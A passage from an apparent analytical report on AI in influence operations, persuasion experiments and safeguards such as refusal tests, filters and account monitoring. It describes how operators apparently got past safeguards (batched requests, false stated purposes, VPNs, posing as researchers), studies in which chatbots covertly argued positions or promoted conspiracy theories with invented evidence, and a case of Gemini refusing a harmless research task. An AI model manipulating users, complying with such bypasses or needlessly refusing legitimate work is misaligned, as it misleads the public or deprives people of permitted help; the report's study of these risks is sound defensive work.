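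| Operation | Ordinary-looking requests | Suspicious requests | Was there a bypass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food | Translations, posts, comments | Editing a plan for election interference | Possibly |
| Trolling Stone | Articles, translations, comments | Help with instructions for running fake accounts | Possibly |
| No Bell | Articles and posts | None described | No sign of one |
| Cyber special operations | Polishing work reports | Planning the smear of Takaichi | No, ChatGPT refused |
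| Data Center Bandwagon | Comments and comic strips | Insults aimed at Li Ying | No, ChatGPT refused |
| Tech and Tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Antisemitic comments | Probably |
| Burke Institute | Promotional posts, replies, logos | None described | No sign of one |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports | Fake leaked documents | Possibly |

The antisemitic comments are the most likely case of users getting past the safeguards, because OpenAI says the users generated them and the content itself was objectionable. The users may not have needed a trick. They asked for many short, casual comments at once, and the model may have treated the batch as a writing task without checking every line. This is a guess, since the prompts are not public.

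The entries marked "possibly" depend on what ChatGPT replied. OpenAI reports that a Fish Food user asked ChatGPT to edit the election proposal, but does not say whether ChatGPT did so. If it did, it helped with a document that already contained the plan, although it refused to help design a political smear in the Takaichi case. Editing and translating can look like clerical work even when the text describes something prohibited.

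The same weakness appears in the work reports. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, but its user still had it polish reports about harassing dissidents. Data Center Bandwagon's operators also had it edit reports on how to keep Facebook from detecting their accounts. A model that refused to discuss such documents at all would be useless to the journalists and investigators who study them. But a request to improve a report for the operation's managers differs from a request to explain one, and the wording is often enough to distinguish them.

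A document forged by Dark Clark may have looked like an ordinary official letter. The operators claimed to have sent a message in May 2026 from a fake email address for a regional education authority. A real employee of such an authority might well use ChatGPT to draft a letter.

Most of the other requests were like the retired nurse's letter to the newspaper. Many Americans do blame data centres for their electricity bills, and a chatbot should help them say so. The June operators broke OpenAI's rules by pretending to be those Americans, which nobody could tell from a single comment. The operators used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, to get around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia and China. This gave them access to ChatGPT but didn't change what the model would write.

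Google does report attempts to manipulate Gemini through prompts, but by hackers rather than propagandists. Some hackers told Gemini that they were security researchers, for instance. Google also found groups that shared pools of accounts and automated registration, which makes suspending accounts less effective. Propagandists could use the same methods, though they need them less when the model already answers their requests.

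This evidence can't rule out bypasses in the cases that look ordinary. If a user gets a model to comply by stating a false purpose, an investigator who reads the conversation later may believe that purpose. The provider would then record the request as ordinary, and the table would list the case as showing no sign of a bypass.

### How far to trust the providers' reports

The companies have evidence that nobody else has. A social media platform can see an account posting in English, while OpenAI can see that its operator writes instructions in Russian and asks ChatGPT to remove the Russian traces. OpenAI can also read the progress reports that operators paste into ChatGPT. The investigation of the Burke Institute began with AI-generated posts and led to a network that OpenAI believes nobody had reported before.

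However, each company mainly sees how its own product is used. The operator of No Bell used both ChatGPT and Gemini, and the Chinese police user's colleagues reportedly ran models on their own machines. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the misuse the company found on Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Companies can learn some of what they miss by sharing leads, as Meta did when it alerted OpenAI to No Bell.

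Detected operations may also be more careless than undetected ones. Suppose that 100 careless and 100 careful operations use a chatbot, and the provider finds 50 of the careless ones but only five of the careful ones. A reader of its reports would conclude that about nine in ten operators are careless, when the true share is half. The low engagement in the published cases could partly reflect this bias, although careful operators would still need to attract followers.

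The companies also choose which cases to publish. They do not disclose how many operations they investigated or left out, so their reports cannot show how common such misuse is or whether it is growing. Both companies have some interest in reporting that they catch offenders and that their products give offenders no great advantage. None of OpenAI's first five cases scored above Category 2, but one in 2026 reached Category 5. The difference might reflect more successful operations, better investigation or a different choice of cases.

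OpenAI had a more direct interest in the June report, because it depends on new data centres and the report associates criticism of them with covert Chinese propaganda. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans would oppose a data centre near their home than a nuclear power plant. A Category 1 campaign on X cannot explain opposition on that scale. OpenAI acknowledges that the operators exploited existing concerns, and it found no evidence that they shifted public opinion.

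Much of what the companies know about an operation's success comes from its operators, who have reason to impress their superiors. In the October cases, operators reported that one campaign had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. Such claims are more useful when investigators can check them against public posts, as OpenAI did with the hashtag about Takaichi. A match shows that the campaign posted the material, but not that it caused everything the operators took credit for.

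In October 2024, OpenAI put a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with websites in Britain. OpenAI had to correct the rating after VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledged. Outsiders could find the error because the websites were public, but they have no comparable way to check what an operator asked ChatGPT or Gemini, or what the chatbot replied.

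## What the content does to audiences and targets

False or hateful content can change what people believe, hurt the people it attacks, and make audiences doubt true information. Each effect needs its own evidence because one can occur without the others. For example, a sexualised fake can harm the person it depicts even if nobody believes it is real.

### How far one conversation can move people

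Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

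| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | about 13 points |

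The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were wrong.

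In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

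Chatbots can shift voters' views without any bypass of their safeguards, though views of candidates may be harder to move than views of policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes experiments in which a chat of about six minutes moved US voters nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that opposition voters across four countries shifted by 10 percentage points or more in many cases.

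### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

The participants in those experiments were paid to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot pushes a view on people who are using it for something else. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups.

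For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden system instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot over the same period. One of these two groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point figure has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert arguments may have had no effect on that question alone. A scale combining three questions showed a small effect that was barely statistically significant.

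The chatbot had few chances to argue its position. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that even participants who received the covert arguments shifted less than a fifth as much as those in the open conversation.

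Timing probably explains part of that gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a covert argument could be weeks old by the final survey. Among participants who had an opening for the subject within a day of the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument rose to about two-fifths of the open conversation's. Velez and colleagues warn against treating that comparison as causal, but it fits the rapid fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

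Participants who got the covert arguments also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it. A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder or raise politics more often, but that would make the manipulation easier to detect.

### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots can make people believe things that are almost certainly false. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model the researchers had told to argue for or against it. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories as false.

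| Model arguing for the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Change in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 85% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 |

Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard version followed the same instruction. Claude, Grok and Gemini also complied without a bypass, although the instructions openly allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, so its users ended up believing the theory less. Claude had refused almost every request in the tests of persuasion on extreme topics such as radicalisation, so a model's record on one kind of harmful persuasion does not reliably predict its behaviour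 on another.

Apart from GPT-5.2, the models were on average about as good at spreading these beliefs as at reducing them. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting theories but barely changed how well it debunked them. It could still raise belief somewhat by selecting true but misleading facts. This would be hard for a fact-checker to deal with, since each statement might be accurate on its own.

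The experiments probably overstate the effect on the general public, because they tested undecided people, who are easier to persuade than people who have made up their minds. When a second conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims, belief fell below its starting level. But that correction came within minutes, and most people misled by a chatbot would never get one.

Belief also did not lead directly to sharing. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Chatbots that argued against a theory cut the proportion of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Those that argued for one raised it by 9 points at most. People may hesitate to publicly endorse a theory they privately suspect is true.

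### Why a post is not a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Paying people to talk with a chatbot guarantees that they receive the message, but someone scrolling past a post may read only a few words of it, and the post cannot answer objections.

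Experiments with single AI-written texts have the same limit, because participants have to read what they are given, but the experiments do show that such texts can persuade. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI-written text can be as convincing as text by human experts. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages that GPT-4o wrote in favour of four policies, and found that telling readers an AI model was the author did not make the messages less persuasive. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants, in which a misleading AI-written article affected people's reasoning whether they thought a person or a machine had written it.

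Field experiments on advertising test both steps together and find much smaller effects. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites one in which 1.7 million persuadable US voters received an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. In another, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no detectable change in turnout or in views of the candidates.

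A simple product combines the two steps:

total change = people reached × average change per person

Suppose three campaigns want to shift voters' views on a basic income proposal. The first two rows below use the effects Velez and colleagues measured. The third assumes a post changes the mind of one viewer in a thousand, which may well be too high. Its audience is the number of views of the most viewed tweet in OpenAI's Fish Food case, counting every view as a different person. The other two audiences are invented.

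| Method | People reached | Average change | Net voters moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation each | 20,000 | 21 points | 4,200 |
| Covert arguments in a popular chatbot | 2,000,000 | 1 point | 20,000 |
| A widely seen post | 150,000 | 0.1 points | 150 |

The covert campaign has the largest estimated effect because of its reach, but its estimate is also the least certain. Within the margin of error, it could move anywhere from 32,000 voters away from the campaign's position to 74,000 toward it. Of the 4,200 voters, about 620 would still be persuaded several months later if the effect faded as much as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up.

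An outside operator would find it hard to fill in the second column. Twenty thousand strangers have to agree to discuss a policy with a chatbot, and only the company that runs a popular chatbot can change what two million users read. Some political campaigns have openly started trying to discuss policy with voters through chatbots. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that these chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse.

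### Supply, demand and attention

If misinformation is harder to spread than to produce, making it easier to produce may not increase its effect very much. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that concern about generative AI was overblown for this reason. More supply increases consumption only if people want misinformation they cannot find, or if there is too little of it, and they see no evidence of either. The internet already holds plenty of false stories that nobody reads. The average user sees few of them, and a small group of very active people, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, sees most.

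Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that improving the quality of misinformation would not change its effect much. Anyone could already fake a photograph with Photoshop, yet people who spread false stories often just put a new caption on an old picture, because their audience cares more about the story than about how well it is made. AI can also improve reliable news, which people see far more often. For misinformation to benefit more overall, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. The three researchers acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with strong news media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

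Schroeder and colleagues argue that an operation can create demand for a fringe view by using thousands of AI personas to make it look popular, because people adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think. They accept that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI removes. But the AI-run accounts that researchers have found on X had very few followers, and personas can't make a view look popular if nobody sees them.

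*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) offers more direct evidence against the sceptics. It found that AI-generated misinformation on X was highly viral even though it tended to come from smaller accounts. Engaging content can therefore sometimes make up for a lack of followers. This does not show whether people see more misinformation overall, because an AI-made picture may take the attention that an older kind of fake would have received.

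Content that only reaches people who want it can also do damage, even if it converts no one. The Stanford researcher Robb Willer found that AI-written political messages had modest effects but reinforced what people already believed. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, he suggests that such messages could increase polarisation.

The demand argument is weakest for people who get false answers from planted pages, since they were not looking for misinformation. Simon and Altay accept that AI-generated content could have more influence where little other information exists, which is where chatbots repeated Kremlin claims most often. They also suggested in 2025 that models might persuade better when the evidence supported them. Costello and colleagues have since found no consistent advantage for true arguments over false ones in changing beliefs,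 so audiences cannot be relied on to reject a false argument once they have heard it in full, though getting them to do so is still harder than persuading them.

### What elections in 2025 and 2026 show

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a rough test of how AI-made political material affects audiences, because there was far more of it than before. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements with total spending of more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). The project thinks the true figure is higher because AI use is hard to detect. Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) reports that most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents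 in invented scenes.

A month before the vote, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) called AI disinformation a leading danger to the elections. After the vote, Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reported heavy Republican losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. Similarly, in Moldova's September 2025 election, Igor Grosu's party kept its parliamentary majority despite the false claims of fraud and the fabricated report about him.

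These results fit the sceptics' argument better than the warnings. Supply grew more than two-thousandfold in the United States, and the side that used it most lost. But we can't tell from an election result what effect the advertisements had. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and the Republicans might have lost more seats without the advertisements. Even Velez and colleagues' experiment, with 2,566 people, was too small to distinguish a 1-point change in support from none. A change that small could decide a close race without being noticeable in a national result.

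The midterms also provide evidence on only part of the problem. Campaigns paid to show voters most of this material, which a covert operation usually cannot do, and a cartoonish attack by a named opponent may deceive fewer people than a forged news report. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that researchers who met shortly before the vote still considered the effectiveness of AI in elections an open question.

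### Harm to the people attacked

Fabricated content can harm candidates even when they win. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The scene draws on a familiar slur against Muslims, which hurts whether or not viewers believe the scene is real.

Multiplying reach by average change does not measure harm to targets, since a threat can do harm even if only its target reads it. The fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian could frighten him without convincing anyone that he was dead. If 200 accounts each send a target one message, a moderator sees 200 fairly minor insults, but the target has to read them all, work out whether any is a serious threat, and decide whether to keep posting.

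Schroeder and colleagues expect AI personas to make such campaigns cheap and to target politicians, journalists, academics and dissidents with abuse that adapts to their replies. They warn that targets may leave public life before anyone can tell the campaign from real criticism. This is a forecast, although the operator behind the fake obituary claimed some success of this kind. If a journalist stops covering a subject, her readers also lose that coverage and may never find out why.

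Some attacks need to persuade only a few people. In Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center says that misinformation has led to threats of violence against US election officials and that AI plays a part in this. Suppose a false video about a county clerk gets a million views and one viewer in 100,000 sends her a threat. She would receive ten threats, even though average opinion would hardly have changed.

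Impersonation also harms people by using their good name. In *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, Malkoç (2026) discusses fake videos in which real doctors appear to recommend treatments. Listeners recognise AI voice clones only about 60% of the time, so a doctor may have to convince her own patients that she never gave the advice.

For sexualised fakes, the argument about supply and demand leads to the opposite conclusion. Simon, Altay and Mercier themselves mention nonconsensual pornography as a problem that alarm about misinformation can overshadow, and note that it harms women even when it does not spread widely. People who want false stories about vaccines can already find thousands, but someone who wants a sexual picture of a particular colleague usually cannot find one, and making a realistic fake used to take some skill. A chatbot that will put her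 in a bikini on request removes the need for that skill. There may be only one man who wants the picture, and it may circulate only within one office.

The woman in the picture may then have to explain it to her employer or family, ask websites to take it down, and wonder who else has seen it. She may also remove her own photographs from the internet, which harms her professionally if her work depends on being visible.

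The evidence on how often these harms occur, and how badly they affect people's health and careers, is much weaker than the evidence on persuasion. Researchers cannot ethically assign people at random to be harassed, so they have to ask victims. Victims often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the abuse, and those who have withdrawn from public life are the hardest to find. This makes it difficult to say how much AI has added to existing harassment.

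### Trust in true information

Fakes can also make people doubt things that are real. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a dishonest person can dismiss a genuine recording as one of them, an advantage called the "liar's dividend". Simon, Altay and Mercier consider the evidence for it limited and point out that politicians denied real recordings long before generative AI. They think the audience's existing trust in the person making the denial matters more.

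Surveys find a link between misinformation and distrust, but its direction is unclear. Malkoç cites a survey in which people who often saw health misinformation on social media had 1.66 times the odds of distrusting health care institutions. If 20% of other people distrusted these institutions, about 29% of those who often saw misinformation would. The misinformation may have caused the distrust, or distrustful people may follow accounts that post it.

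Too much suspicion can do more damage than too little, because most of the news people see is true. If someone who reads 95 accurate reports and 5 false ones becomes suspicious enough to reject an extra 10% of each, she will on average reject 9.5 more accurate reports and only 0.5 more false ones. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news.

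Warnings can make this worse. In the experiments with the misleading article, warning people in advance about AI-generated information lowered their trust in such information generally but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting its claims afterwards did reduce it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made people rate content as less accurate, with few wider effects. This is compatible with the finding that labels do not reduce persuasion, since a reader can rate an article as less accurate and still be influenced by its argument.

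Misleading chatbots can increase people's trust in AI. Costello and colleagues found that participants' trust rose after the conversations, and in their first experiment it rose more when the chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory than against one. Participants also found the misleading chatbot more informative and more cooperative, probably because it agreed with something they already half believed.

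In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries less about deliberate deception than about careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations. Trust in elections could fall if people come to think that politicians are using AI to rig them, even if this rarely happens. Chatbots are also little help to people checking suspicious pictures. In Brennan Center tests described by Ahmed (2026) in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

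## How providers, platforms and the law limit the harm

A provider can refuse a request, block the answer, or close the account weeks later. A platform can act only after someone posts the answer, and most legal action comes later still. These measures rely on different information, so they fail in different cases.

### What the companies' refusal scores measure

A model trained to refuse can base its response on the whole conversation, but not on what the user will later do with the answer. Independent tests of this training have had very mixed results. ChatGPT and Claude had clean records on health text, but ChatGPT also produced fake newspaper pages. Providers also run their own tests and publish some of the results with each new model, in documents that OpenAI calls system cards and Google calls model cards.

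OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers Sol and Luna, two models that OpenAI brought into ChatGPT on 6 August. It gives the share of responses that contained nothing OpenAI's policies prohibit:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, text | 96.5% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Hate, text with an image | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Extremism, text | 94.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
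| Sexual content, text | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |

OpenAI built the text tests from real conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. It ran the models without filters and at their lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use of ChatGPT. A needless refusal passes the tests because it contains nothing prohibited.

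Three earlier versions scored 100% on hateful text, so the newer models look slightly worse. The difference may be only one or two answers. A test of 57 conversations would produce scores of 100%, 98.2% and 96.5% with zero, one and two failures. OpenAI does not say how many conversations it used, and some larger tests would produce the same percentages. With 57 conversations, a model that failed 5% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one of every 19 runs of the test.

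OpenAI considers only one change in the table statistically significant, Sol's drop on sexual content, and it uses an extra safeguard to keep graphic erotic text from reaching users. The card has no separate score for harassment or misinformation. It reports that Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, but a model that makes fewer mistakes may still write a falsehood on request.

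OpenAI has since released two newer generations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety tests, except for a statistically insignificant drop on hateful requests with images. OpenAI then published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

OpenAI measures resistance to bypasses separately. One of its tests for Astra used a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models, half of them by an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training. In another, an automated attacker changed its approach over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts, which is much harder than refusing once.

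OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity bypass tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI gives no matching figure for hate speech or fake news, because the fixed test set covers only biology, violence and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise tests resistance to bypasses for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. Training against one kind of bypass may help against others, but a model can recognise a request for attack code more easily than an article made hateful by its selection of facts.

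Astra has also become more resistant to prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests, which hid malicious instructions in outside material, it resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded. This helps against hidden instructions in web pages and files, but not against planted pages that just state a falsehood.

Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) gives only changes from the previous model, including −3.9% for text safety and −2.6% for safety in several languages. These seem to be improvements, since Google says the new model was safer overall and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* labels the same text measure "lower is better". Gemini 3.7 Flash did 1.17 percentage points worse on that measure than its predecessor.

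Readers cannot tell how safe these models are without a starting failure rate, because a fall of 3.9 points could be from 5% to 1.1% or from 50% to 46.1%. Google's staff reviewed the flagged losses for Gemini 3.5 Flash and judged the overwhelming majority to be false alarms or minor, but the model card gives no separate score for hate or harassment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports another slight decline in languages other than English, where refusals already tended to be weaker.

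### Why filters flag mostly honest users

Filters that check requests have to judge harm from the wording alone. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 2, an older version of Meta's filter, on bypass prompts written by software. Given only the prompts, it caught 71.6% of those from one attack method. The prompts it missed included a request for a fake news story meant to cause panic, which the target model then helped to plan.

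A filter that reads the answer as well as the prompt has more evidence, but the provider has to generate the whole answer first, even if the filter then blocks it. Cai and colleagues instead had very small models quickly draft answers to the same prompt and gave the filter those drafts to read. This cut the share of missed bypass prompts by an average of 32.4% compared with checking prompts alone, though results varied greatly between attacks and models. It also took 97% less time than checking the large model's finished answer.

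All three methods correctly passed about 98% of harmless prompts. That sounds high, but misuse is rare compared with ordinary use. Suppose that users send a provider 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 950 malicious requests and misses 50. It also flags 1% of 9,999,000 legitimate requests, or 99,990. The share of flags that are correct is

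950 ÷ (950 + 99,990) = 0.94%

More than 99 of every 100 flagged requests are therefore legitimate. The table compares this filter with one that performs like Llama Guard 2 in the experiment, and with two checks in a row:

| Filter | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Catches 71.6%, wrongly flags 2% | 716 | 199,980 | 0.4% |
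| Two checks, each with the first filter's rates | 903 | 1,000 | 47% |

The last row assumes that the two filters make independent mistakes. Real filters tend to misclassify the same texts, such as a friendly post that contains the word "gay", so a second check would help less than the row shows.

A filter's flags are much more likely to be correct where misuse is common. If 1,000 of 10,000 requests were malicious, the first filter would still stop 950 and wrongly flag just 90, so 91% of its flags would be correct. This is a good reason to filter more strictly for accounts already under suspicion.

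Silently sending flagged requests for a second check inconveniences far fewer people than blocking them all. Companies that build on a provider's model often decide for themselves how to handle flagged content. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, they can set the probability or severity of harm at which the Gemini API on its business platform blocks an answer, and the default since Gemini 2.5 Flash has been no blocking. Companies can instead tell the model in its system instructions what to avoid, but Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* warns that determined attackers may get past these instructions and advises adding filters.

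### People who need to discuss harmful content

Chatbots are much more likely to refuse legitimate requests from some people than from others. A novelist may need a demagogue's speech to sound persuasive, and a content moderator may have to paste hundreds of racist posts into a chatbot to sort them. Someone leaving an abusive partner may quote his messages and ask whether they amount to a threat. If the messages contain slurs and sexual insults, as they may, a filter that reacts to those words will block the request.

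Safety refusals can also obstruct research. Lantern, which makes software for getting round internet censorship, summarises a case from *Dual Standards* (2026), a study of how chatbots moderate their answers. The researchers gave models the harmless task of judging whether an answer was more or less moderated. Gemini refused on safety grounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed every judgement.

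Rules against misinformation can also suppress lawful opinion and claims that later become respectable. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, and in May it dropped the rule as the debate about the virus's origin reopened. A chatbot that refused to write such a post would have made the same mistake with everyone who asked. It might also have refused to help a scientist draft a cautious argument for a laboratory leak, because a brief request for that argument looks much like a request for propaganda.

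Better training can reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or lecture the user. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the measure of unjustified refusals changed by only 0.8%. But training can't enable a chatbot to tell whether the retired nurse's letter comes from a nurse, so a stricter rule for such letters would mostly block people with something to say about their hospital.

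### What an account reveals

If one account generates forty letters from forty invented nurses, the pattern looks suspicious even though each letter may look fine alone. Providers can therefore answer a single ambiguous request and still act if such a pattern appears.

Counting flags per account also separates malicious use from legitimate use much more reliably than judging each request alone. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and the 1,000 malicious requests all come from ten accounts. The filter that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests would flag a legitimate account about once on average and a malicious one about 95 times. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least ten flags, it will almost certainly find all ten malicious accounts. The chance that a legitimate account reaches ten flags is less than one in ten million.

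That chance applies only if false flags fall at random, which they don't. If 100 of the honest users are novelists, moderators and researchers whose work triggers the filter half the time, all of them will pass the threshold too. Investigators would then have 110 accounts to examine, ten of them malicious. People can review that many, but suspending all 110 automatically would punish the honest users whom false refusals already hurt.

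OpenAI trained Astra to take a more cautious approach to refusals with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI can also combine warning signs from several conversations, though the public description of this measure concerns self-harm and violence, not influence operations. Google uses filters and protections within the model and disables malicious accounts, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*.

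Investigating accounts has the best record against campaigns. It exposed the networks in OpenAI's reports, but only after ChatGPT had answered many of their requests, and it usually comes too late to stop the first posts. Operators may also use several AI models, as OpenAI notes, or an open-weight model that no provider can monitor. After ChatGPT refused to help with the plan against Takaichi, the plan went ahead with other tools.

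Watching for patterns also reduces users' privacy. The person asking about an abusive partner has good reason not to want an employee to read the conversation, and may not ask for fear that one will. A provider can reduce this risk by having people read conversations only from accounts with many flags and by giving suspended users a way to appeal.

### Limiting a chatbot to vetted sources

A provider can block known propaganda sites or limit the chatbot to approved sources to reduce the risk that it repeats falsehoods from planted pages. Account checks don't protect honest users from these falsehoods.

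Blocking sites is easier than limiting a chatbot to an approved list, but less effective. It hardly changed Claude's answers in GDI's test, probably because other pages carried the same claims. An approved list would exclude those pages too, unless they came from a respectable outlet. Alexa+ repeated no false claims in NewsGuard's test, which suggests that vetted sources help, but Amazon's guardrails may have contributed as much.

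However, approved outlets do not cover everything. If a chatbot can't find a report about a village council, it should say it doesn't know. A model that treats missing evidence as disproof will reject true stories, as Khan and colleagues' fact-checking filter did. A list drawn up in London or California could also leave out small local newspapers and outlets in less common languages, which may be the only reliable sources on an event.

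An approved list of sources does little to stop someone who wants a false article. The model can still invent a story without searching, and accurate details from reliable reports may even make it more convincing.

### Marks that show where content came from

A provenance mark records that an AI system made a piece of content. It can be a visible label, a signed record in the file, or a watermark, which is a faint pattern in the content that software can detect. Signed records such as Content Credentials can include which tool made the content and when, but a screenshot doesn't preserve them. Google's SynthID puts its watermark in an image's pixels, where it can survive some cropping and compression.

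A mark is useful only if the platform checks it and tells viewers. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video that carried Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real footage, and it put the notice in the description, where few viewers would look.

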